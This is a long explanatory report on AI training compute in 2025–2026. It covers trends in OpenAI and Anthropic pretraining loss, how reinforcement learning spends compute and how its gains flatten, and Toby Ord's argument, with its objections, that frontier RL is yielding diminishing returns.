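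gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large run. gw does not claim to be certain but thinks other explanations should have to do better than this one, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. The explanation fits the date of the break well. It also accounts for the size of the fall without requiring research to have become seven times as fast, because several years' progress would appear in a few months.

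These explanations differ mainly in what they predict for 2027. If the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was using up a backlog of research and spare compute, the decline should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI is speeding up research, the fast decline could continue for longer. The unreleased model's lower loss shows that the decline had not stopped by November, but not which explanation is right. A backlog probably explains the start of the fall better than AI help does, though it is quite likely that both contributed, along with larger runs.

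### Anthropic's loss and the capability indices

Anthropic's chief science officer published a similar curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). On METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

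The company with the lower loss does not necessarily have the better model, because the two companies used different test data and may have used different tokenizers. Some text is easier to predict, so the same model would have a lower loss on code full of standard phrases than on varied prose. The slopes are also hard to compare, because how fast the loss falls depends on how far it is above the floor, and each dataset has its own floor. Comparisons between models from one company are safer if the company keeps the test the same.

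METR also noticed that two measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index, conflict with OpenAI's loss. Neither index has a break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, though OpenAI's loss was almost flat during those years.

Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they need. A model that uses long outputs better can therefore score higher even if its base model has hardly improved.

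OpenAI's models have improved in these two ways at different times. If better use of tokens drove most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, and better base models drove more of them in 2026, the indices could keep rising steadily while the loss changed direction. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Giving every model the same small number of output tokens could test the hypothesis. If it is right, the scores should then have a clearer break in 2026.

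### What happened between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's main base models barely improved at predicting this code for almost three years, unless the change of tokenizer hid some progress. But pretraining still worked. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss in the middle of the period, Anthropic's loss kept falling, and OpenAI's loss fell again in 2026. The stall seems to have been limited to OpenAI's widely sold models.

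Loss can also stay flat while models become cheaper to serve, because a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. AI companies moved toward such models after GPT-4, so OpenAI may have spent much of its growing budget on making models cheaper to run.

A shortage of inference memory gives a company a reason to keep its models small, but it would not by itself keep the loss flat. Suppose the loss is 0.42 above the floor, with half of that due to the limited number of parameters and half to the limited amount of text. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.105. Using the same compute to enlarge both the model and the amount of text lowers it by 0.123. The penalty for keeping the model the same size is small at first, but it grows with each further increase in compute. A memory shortage can explain OpenAI's flat loss only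 if the company also made its models smaller, lacked enough text or used the extra compute for something else. Failed training runs would also explain it.

Compute and parameter counts for each model would settle much of this. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOPs instead of dates, since a plot against dates can't show whether the improvement came mostly from more compute or from better data and methods. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were on the same curve, OpenAI would have just used more compute, and returns to scale would be unchanged. If GPT-6.2 Astra were well below the curve, better data and methods would explain most of the improvement.

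## How reinforcement learning spends compute and how its gains flatten

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published describe base models, before any reinforcement learning (RL). RL uses chips very differently from pretraining. Most of the time goes into generating rollouts, so RL depends on fast memory much as serving does. The gains also shrink as a run goes on, and since late 2025 several groups have measured the decline.

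### One training step

An RL run consists of hundreds or thousands of steps. Each step begins with a batch of tasks, such as 48 mathematics problems. The model writes a group of rollouts, often 8 to 16, for each task, and each rollout gets a score, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The system then compares the scores within each group. The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an "advantage" of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It then sends the new weights to the machines that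 generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

If every rollout in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that generating those rollouts still uses just as much compute. With groups of 16 rollouts, a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail every attempt in 85 per cent of groups. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

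### Where the time goes

Qin, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Seer* that generating rollouts took 87 per cent of the time in Moonshot's RL training of Kimi K2, training on them 10 per cent and sending out new weights 3 per cent. For two other models, they measured generation at 63 and 84 per cent of the time. Gholipour and colleagues found lower shares for generation, 49 per cent with fairly short answers and 58 per cent with longer reasoning. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports 64 to 82 per cent, with the share again rising as answers got longer. Decoding took more than nine tenths of that generation time.

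Generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so the amount of arithmetic does not explain these shares. In the K2 run, generation took almost nine times as long as training, which means the chips did arithmetic about 26 times more slowly while generating. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the low speed to limited HBM bandwidth.

The chips also spend much of a step nearly idle, because the model can't start the next step until the longest rollout has finished. Qin and colleagues saw rollouts range from a few hundred tokens to 96,000. In one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that half the rollouts finished within 13 seconds and 99 per cent within 30, but the last took about 88. The system therefore spent about two thirds of its generation time on the final 1 per cent. A company serving customers could use the idle chips for other requests,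 but in RL the next rollouts have to wait for the new weights.

Memory also complicates scheduling. A rollout's KV cache can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. If the system starts too many rollouts at once, it runs out of memory partway through and has to discard some caches and recompute them later, but if it starts too few, much of the memory stays empty early in the step. To address this, Qin and colleagues split rollouts into pieces that can move between machines. They also used one early attempt at each task to predict how long the others would be, and added a form of speculative decoding. Together, these changes raised throughput by 44 to 104 per cent without changing what the model learned from.

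When the same chips both generate and train, the two jobs compete for memory. *CTRL* (2026) describes a model whose data structures for training would alone take 30.5 GiB per chip. Each chip has only 24 GiB, so the system keeps them in ordinary memory. Using separate machines for generation and training doesn't fully remove the problem. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a report on training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, describes how all six generating engines crashed when the first new weights arrived, because the incoming data needed 4.8 GiB and the KV cache had left only 3.3 GiB free. The engineers had to shrink the cache. They kept the model's lookup table, about 95 GiB, in ordinary memory, so tables of this kind can add parameters without using more HBM.

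For a very large model, the main difficulty is the time one long rollout takes. The table assumes the 30-trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, no speculative decoding and a longest rollout of 100,000 tokens in every step. It counts only generation, over 7,400 steps, the length of the longest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

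| Machine | Tokens per second | Time per step | Time for 7,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten B200 servers working in turn | 4 | 6.5 hours | 5.5 years |
| GB300 rack | 38 | 43 minutes | 7 months |
| Vera Rubin rack | 80 | 21 minutes | 3.5 months |

Buying more racks would let the company generate more rollouts in each step but would not make the longest one finish sooner. On eight-chip servers, a long RL run on this model would be impractically slow, which supports Nesov's view that large models could not get much RL until larger domains were available. With rollouts of a million tokens, the run would take almost three years even on the Vera Rubin rack.

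### Training on slightly old rollouts

The usual remedy is asynchronous training, in which some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips for generation and 16 for training. After each update, the training chips sent the new weights to the generation chips, which continued their unfinished rollouts. This method reached about the same final score as one that generated rollouts in large batches, but used much less compute because fewer chips sat idle.

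The drawback is that the model learns from rollouts generated by an older version of itself. An update is supposed to make the current model's good attempts more likely, but an old rollout may not resemble anything the current model would generate. Training software corrects for this by comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to each token, but the correction becomes less reliable as the versions grow more different. Khatri and colleagues found that a maximum lag of eight updates worked best.

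Longer lags can lower a model's scores or make training collapse. In *GAC* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.8 per cent on seven reasoning tests after synchronous training. With a lag of 16 updates, it scored 4 to 5 points lower under two established correction methods, while a new method brought the score back to 53.7. At a lag of 32, training with plain GRPO collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that training of Llama models became unstable when the product of lag and learning rate reached a roughly constant value. To stay stable, a system that doubles its lag would therefore have to change the weights about half as much in each update.

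Another option is to discard the oldest rollouts. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that discarding them improved learning on six mathematics tests and kept the time advantage of asynchronous training. But long rollouts are the most likely to be old, and may be the ones that solve the hardest problems. Qin and colleagues raise the related concern that short rollouts finish first and fill the early batches.

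A slow model makes all of this worse. Suppose the trainers update the weights every five minutes. At 80 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens spans about four updates, which is harmless, but one of a million tokens spans about 42. Sending new weights to the generators partway through a rollout helps, because then only the early tokens come from very old weights. Asynchronous training can keep the chips busy, but it can't make a long rollout finish faster.

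### How much a pass or fail can teach

A pass-or-fail score also contains very little information. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares it with next-token prediction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, learning which token comes next provides up to about 16 bits. A model that already predicts text well gets less, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, however long the rollout was. It provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, and averages 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 or 99 per cent.

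Ord concludes that RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pretraining does. The fraction depends roughly on the length of the rollout. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before getting its score receives at most a thousandth of a bit per token, and one that writes a million receives at most a millionth. Counting 3 bits for each pretraining token instead of 1 would make pretraining's advantage three times as large. Ord had to guess the rollout lengths used at the leading companies. DeepSeek-R1's published rollouts suggested more than 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models, and a million was a rough estimate for programming tasks that take a person an hour or two.

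The figure for pretraining has probably fallen since then. OpenAI's newest models reached a loss of about 0.80 on the company's code, or 1.2 bits per token, and no model could learn all of that. This narrows the gap slightly, but a factor of two or three makes little difference to a ratio of a million.

A stronger reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from web text, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, is of little use, while knowing whether a program worked is nearly always useful. Ord accepts this point, and also that the calculation gives only an upper limit and a model may learn far less. RL has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming, so the few bits it provides must be very useful.

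Partial credit can also increase the information a rollout provides, up to ten bits if a checker scores ten stages of a task separately. In theory, a score stored as a 32-bit number could provide 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Developers also have to find stages worth scoring. A programming task may have dozens of tests, but a proof with one wrong step may deserve no credit.

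The argument also doesn't explain by itself why returns to RL would diminish. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining throughout a run, every gain would take 10,000 times the compute, but a tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same improvement late in the run as early on. Returns diminish faster if rollouts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, a hundredfold increase in compute produces only ten times as many rollouts.

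Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information makes RL narrow, so that a model would become very good at the tasks it practises but improve little at anything else. Experiments partly support this. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on mathematics and found steady gains on other mathematics tests, slight gains in programming and science, and losses on logic puzzles for the larger models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many other tasks, one model improved and the other got worse. The effect outside the practised subject therefore depends on the base model, and one can't assume it will be small or harmful.

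### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the gains from RL directly. They found that a model's score R after C GPU-hours of RL follows

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

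(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this ratio by 10^B.

Suppose a model's score starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.70, with B = 0.6 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. The last column of the table extends a straight line through the first three scores.

| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the row above | Straight line |
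|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.38 | – | 0.38 |
| 10⁴ | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10⁵ | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 10⁶ | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 10⁷ | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Up to 10⁵ GPU-hours, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.12 to the score, so these scores show no sign of a ceiling. The next tenfold increase adds only half as much, and by 10⁷ GPU-hours, extrapolating the earlier trend overestimates the score by 0.17. (Gains are calculated from unrounded scores.)

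The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most experiments trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model attempted 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Another run used 50,000 GPU-hours to train Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters.

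Early results predicted later ones well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely matched the scores up to 100,000, and its ceiling was 0.645. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Repeating a shorter run three times gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, fitted to the same 50,000 hours of the longest run, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the real curve was already flattening near 0.65.

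The measured curve was also much steeper than the one in the example. At the measured B of 1.7, a model needs about 13 times as much compute to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its possible gain. At B = 0.6, it needs about 1,500 times as much. The gains from a run on a single kind of task can therefore flatten quite suddenly.

These runs are small by leading companies' standards. Even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit speed, 100,000 chip-hours would come to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half a per cent of the 5 × 10²⁶ that a large company could use on a model in 2024. Nobody has published a comparable curve for a run using anywhere near that much compute.

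### What moves the ceiling

Several of the choices that raised the ceiling were technical. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which disturbs the updates. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision reduced these differences and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer update formulas also gave a much higher ceiling than the common one, DAPO. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised the ceiling too, as did ignoring groups in which every rollout got the same score.

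Khatri and colleagues also raised the performance ceiling by increasing the output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, although the model learned more slowly at first. Larger batches had a similar effect. Both changes are harder to make when a company is short of memory.

Other choices, including asynchronous generation and how the software scales and averages the advantages, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. But the choices don't divide neatly into these two groups. When the researchers combined all the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved. Going back to DAPO, for instance, mainly lowered B, from 2.01 to 1.77. The improvements apparently overlap, so a sound method can lose one without much harm.

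A ceiling measured in this way therefore applies only to the method, model and set of tasks used to measure it. If a run flattens at 0.52, the model may have reached the limit of what it can learn, or rounding errors in its last layer may be limiting its performance.

### Straight lines in 2026

Companies have since reported RL results that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this trend in the model's success rate on its training tasks, and a smooth rise in accuracy on tasks it had not practised. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the same pattern over thousands of steps for a model with a trillion total parameters and 35 billion active. Counting steps instead of compute makes Meta's returns look better than they are if rollouts got longer during training, because later steps then used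 more compute than earlier ones. Meta did penalise long reasoning, which would limit this effect.

A straight line is consistent with the curve with a ceiling, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight line because most of its runs were too short to locate a ceiling. In the worked example, doubling the compute from 10⁵ GPU-hours gives a score of 0.643 on the curve and 0.656 on the line. The difference is smaller than the 0.02 by which ceilings varied between repeated runs.

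Tan and colleagues used a third form, in which the share of problems the model fails falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. It fitted their results very closely, including those of a 72-billion-parameter model they had left out of the fit. The form describes the fast early part of a run, but it always predicts a perfect score with enough compute, so it can't show the score at which the run will level off.

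Cheng and colleagues compared the curve and the line in October 2026. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued the runs to step 350, which used nearly twice the compute. Both forms explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the early scores on average. In the run trained only on mathematics, later scores stayed closer to the straight line. In the run that also included programming problems, several scores flattened, and the curve with a ceiling predicted them better.

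Predictions for mathematics and for average scores were reliable up to about twice the compute, but those for programming and planning tests were less so. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically, in a simplified model of RL, that both forms are good approximations over a limited range. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about three at most. A company deciding whether to use ten times as much RL would have to extend these fits well beyond any published test, to a range where their predictions differ greatly.

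### How much the base model matters

Larger models learn more from the same RL compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, Scout matched the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the GPU-hours and had a much higher ceiling. GPU-hours include time spent waiting for memory, so the larger model was the better choice even though its tokens took more work to generate. But Scout fits easily on a few chips, and the result may not hold for a model that barely fits on a whole rack.

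The advantage of size also seems to level off. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that learning efficiency k depends on model size N as

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum rate, and one with 3N₀ parameters learns at three quarters of it. The improvement was slight beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more steps. Llama models followed the same formula. All of these models are dense, so the results don't show whether total or active parameters matter more for a mixture of experts.

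Better pretraining helps RL in two ways, according to Shen and colleagues. They studied chess because they needed hundreds of training runs that each took little compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the relationship between loss and score became almost perfect as RL compute increased. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL, while model size affected the speed less. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. If this pattern holds at large scale, OpenAI's fall in pretraining loss during 2026 should also have made its RL more productive.

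The best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. RL on a weak base model wasted compute, but after a certain amount of pretraining, more RL improved the model more than pretraining on further games did. The largest budgets in these experiments were around 10²¹ FLOP, so the percentages themselves are weak evidence about the best split for a frontier model.

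Pretraining would matter even more if RL could only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls this a prominent view of RL. The main evidence is that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many tries at each problem. A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. RL may raise that success rate to 60 per cent without adding any problem to those the model can solve. Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually lowered the share of mathematics problems that a model solved within 1,024 attempts, even as its first attempts improved.

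But RL evidently can make a model succeed where it almost never did before, though it needs a few lucky successes to start from. RL on mathematics raised the Qwen base model's first-attempt success on a planning task called BoxNet from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. In the chess experiments, RL sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5 per cent, mostly on hard puzzles, but it also strengthened wrong moves on those puzzles.

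### Whether new tasks help

A company can reuse RL tasks many times. Tan and colleagues kept total training fixed and reduced the number of different problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 repeats the models began to overfit. A set of 50,000 problems therefore lasts a long time, and a company whose scores flatten early probably needs harder problems more than additional ones of the same kind. Khatri and colleagues got better results by dropping easy problems, which supports this.

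Each new subject has its own curve, so a plentiful supply of new subjects could keep RL worthwhile long after the first curves have flattened. Suppose a company has used 10⁵ GPU-hours in the worked example. Another 900,000 hours on the same tasks would raise the score by 0.06. Split evenly among nine new subjects with the same curve, those hours would raise the score in each by 0.32.

The example assumes that practice in one subject doesn't interfere with another. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, they saw steady progress in both. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, adding programming problems improved programming, but progress on mathematics tests flattened earlier than in the run on mathematics alone. Microsoft AI trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, much as DeepSeek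 did. Separate training prevents this interference, but the company then has to combine the specialists in one model. It also has to build tasks and a reliable checker for every subject it adds.

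## Whether reinforcement learning is yielding less at frontier companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish reinforcement learning (RL) curves for their own models, and the fitted curves for open models come from much smaller runs. Toby Ord first argued in October 2025 that RL was running out of gains that required little compute. Because so little frontier data is public, his argument relies on a few charts from OpenAI's launches.

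### The slope argument

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two graphs of its score on the AIME mathematics contest. One plotted the score against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used for inference, which grows as the model writes longer chains of reasoning. Both graphs showed compute on a logarithmic axis, over a range of about 100 times. As Ord points out, the score rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent on the inference graph. It rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent on the RL graph, so that line was about half as steep. Going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or 10,000 times as much instead of 100 times.

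These figures are rounded. At 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. A chart from the launch of o3, a later reasoning model, covers a wider range and shows the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times the compute.

Ord also compared models at equal scores. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 used about three times as many tokens to reach the same score. This agrees with the half slope, since three is roughly the square root of ten. On tests of programming and science, o3 used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score, but OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 received. Ord assumes another tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern, so this comparison can't confirm it.

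Ord then makes a much bolder estimate of how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one of them based on board-game programs, suggest that using 1,000 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, it would need 1,000 squared, or a million, times the compute.

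The exchange rate between inference and training was estimated before reasoning models existed. The estimate of the rate between reinforcement learning and inference comes mainly from contest mathematics, over a 10,000-fold range at most. Both rates affect the exponent, so modest changes to them make a very large difference to the answer.

| Assumptions | RL increase for a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|
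| Ord's own | 1,000,000 times |
| RL line 55 per cent as steep as inference, as the o1 scores imply | 280,000 times |
| 100 times the inference matches 100 times the training | 10,000 times |
| Better methods make the RL line as steep as the inference line | 1,000 times |

Ord calls the million-fold figure an educated guess. OpenAI's charts give the half slope some direct support, but the million-fold figure deserves little weight.

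### What another tenfold increase costs

Early increases in RL added little to total training compute, but once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. By Nesov's estimate of training budgets, that would take up nearly two years of budget growth, leaving none for pretraining.

Ord estimates that by November 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Ord calculates that an increase of roughly that size would take five years of the world's electricity and a million data centres with 200,000 chips each, the number xAI used to train Grok 4.

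A company can get the same gain from ten times as much RL compute or from letting the model write three times as much for every task. Let R be the RL compute already used and S the compute for serving the model over its life. Scaling RL tenfold adds 9R. Tripling the output adds 2S, if output takes nearly all of the serving compute. Scaling RL therefore takes less compute when S is more than 4.5 times R.

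| RL before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute multiplied by | RL is cheaper if serving exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.09 | 0.045 times pretraining |
| 10 per cent | 1.8 | 0.45 times pretraining |
| 100 per cent | 5.5 | 4.5 times pretraining |
| 1,000 per cent | 9.2 | 45 times pretraining |

For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 82 trillion training tokens, 4.5 times the pretraining compute is enough to serve about 1,100 trillion tokens. Pope's estimate of Gemini's traffic implies about 120 million tokens a second, so Google would serve that many in under four months. Google divides this traffic among several models, but a company with so many users could still find a tenfold increase in RL compute worthwhile when RL already uses as much compute as pretraining. The next tenfold increase would need ten times as much traffic to be worthwhile.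 This is close to Ord's forecast, which allowed for another tenfold or hundredfold increase beyond GPT-5 before RL stopped being cheap.

### How much compute goes to RL

The best-known evidence of how companies divide compute between RL and pretraining is a chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, in which the two used about the same amount. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining. Increasing post-training tenfold from that level would roughly double the combined cost of pretraining and post-training.

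Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, went further. In February 2026 it announced that it had scaled RL 20 times further for its Composer 1.5 model than for the previous version, using the same base model. Post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining had. If Cursor took its base model from another developer, it didn't pay for the pretraining, so even the first tenfold increase in RL would have raised its training costs nearly tenfold. It evidently thought a twentyfold increase was worth the money. But Cursor didn't disclose how much compute it used, and its base model may be far smaller than the ones OpenAI trains.

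OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose how they divide training compute between RL and pretraining, so outsiders cannot tell whether RL used as much compute as pretraining in 2026. The answer also depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOPs. In Moonshot's RL run for Kimi K2, training on the rollouts took 10 per cent of the time but accounted for about three quarters of the FLOPs. If that phase ran as fast as pretraining, an RL run with as many chip-hours as pretraining would perform about 13 per cent as many FLOPs (10 per cent divided by three quarters). Companies pay for chip time, so RL can become as expensive as pretraining long before it uses as many FLOPs.

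A large share of training compute for RL does not show whether its returns are high or low. One reader of Ord's essay argued that even if a 5 per cent share were best for general ability, a company might give RL 70 per cent, because RL teaches skills that a model can't learn from existing text.

### Objections to the argument

Ord's exchange rate assumes that extra inference can replace RL, and for many tasks it can't. Readers objected that GPT-4 would never match GPT-5 however long it ran, because RL raises the level of performance at which longer reasoning stops helping. One asked whether xAI could match Grok 4 by giving its base model 100 times the inference compute.

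Ord accepted that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that most of RL's benefit comes from that extra length. The company therefore pays for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord had compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably built on. On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 percentage points at the same output length, and reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 per cent of the total gain on a science test and 92 per cent on a version of AIME.

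According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), RL has made tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, but these tasks usually need long outputs. The objection therefore limits the 10,000-fold figure, which cannot apply to tasks that the weaker model never solves, but it does not remove the cost of longer outputs. That cost can even rise faster than output length, because the chips have to read a growing KV cache for every new token.

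Ord and the reader who raised the objection about Grok 4 also disagreed about how much customers will pay. Many consumers spend about a dollar a day on AI, and Ord doubted that most would go much beyond $10. The reader expected people to pay far more for models that can finish longer and more valuable tasks. Ord thought this more plausible for industrial uses such as programming than for consumers.

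Epoch AI's main reply is that the price of a given ability falls fast. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year, while Ord assumed efficiency gains of about threefold a year. After a thousandfold increase in inference, the cost would take about six years to return to its original level at Ord's rate, and three at Epoch AI's fastest.

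Falling prices help people who want last year's abilities more than those who want the newest. Benchmarks may also overstate how much prices have fallen, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. Even so, costs are falling so quickly that the burden Ord described as lasting only delays most users' access to new abilities by a few years.

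Ord attributed the poor slope to RL giving a model very little information. Another objection is that such an inefficiency, if constant, would lower the line without changing its slope.

Ord agreed that the explanation did not quite fit and suggested a partial fix. As DeepSeek trained R1, the average rollout grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, so total compute grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This would halve the slope. The objector accepted the calculation and guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, rather than three times as many, as Ord had estimated. A GPT-sized jump would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL compute. Developers might also improve the slope by limiting rollout length or supplying better tasks.

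Epoch AI also stresses that the data are thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes that originally had no numbers. In a published study at much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. A similar improvement at OpenAI would make the RL line about as steep as the inference line. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI thinks methods have probably improved a good deal since o3, but it has no curve from a frontier company to show this.

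### Progress after the first reasoning models

By August 2025 there had been enough large RL runs for an early check. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case that heavy RL might bring the horizon to eight hours by then. Instead, it was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was roughly 50 per cent faster than before, without any very large jumps.

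If the faster growth came from RL catching up with pretraining, it might end once RL had caught up. A year of doubling every 135 days brings as much progress as 568 days at the historical rate, so after one such year, later models would arrive about seven months earlier than otherwise.

Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their RL at this kind of work. That would support the view that RL mainly improves performance on the kinds of tasks used in training, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

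In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI made the most specific forecast of when RL scaling would slow. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3 within months. Josh You argued that this pace could last only until RL used a large part of a company's training compute, perhaps by 2026. After that, RL could grow only as fast as total compute, and gains from reasoning would converge with overall progress at the frontier.

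The forecast about compute can't be checked without knowing what share of their compute the companies spend on RL. Progress at the frontier has not visibly slowed. In Epoch AI's table of record scores on its Capabilities Index, the best model scored about 147.5 points in June 2025, 155.1 in December and 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year in both halves of the period. Each score is uncertain by about three points, so a moderate slowdown could have gone undetected.

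This doesn't refute You's argument, because pretraining began to improve again in the same months. RL could have contributed less while better base models made up the difference. Testing this requires comparing models with about the same pretraining loss.

### Gains without a better base model

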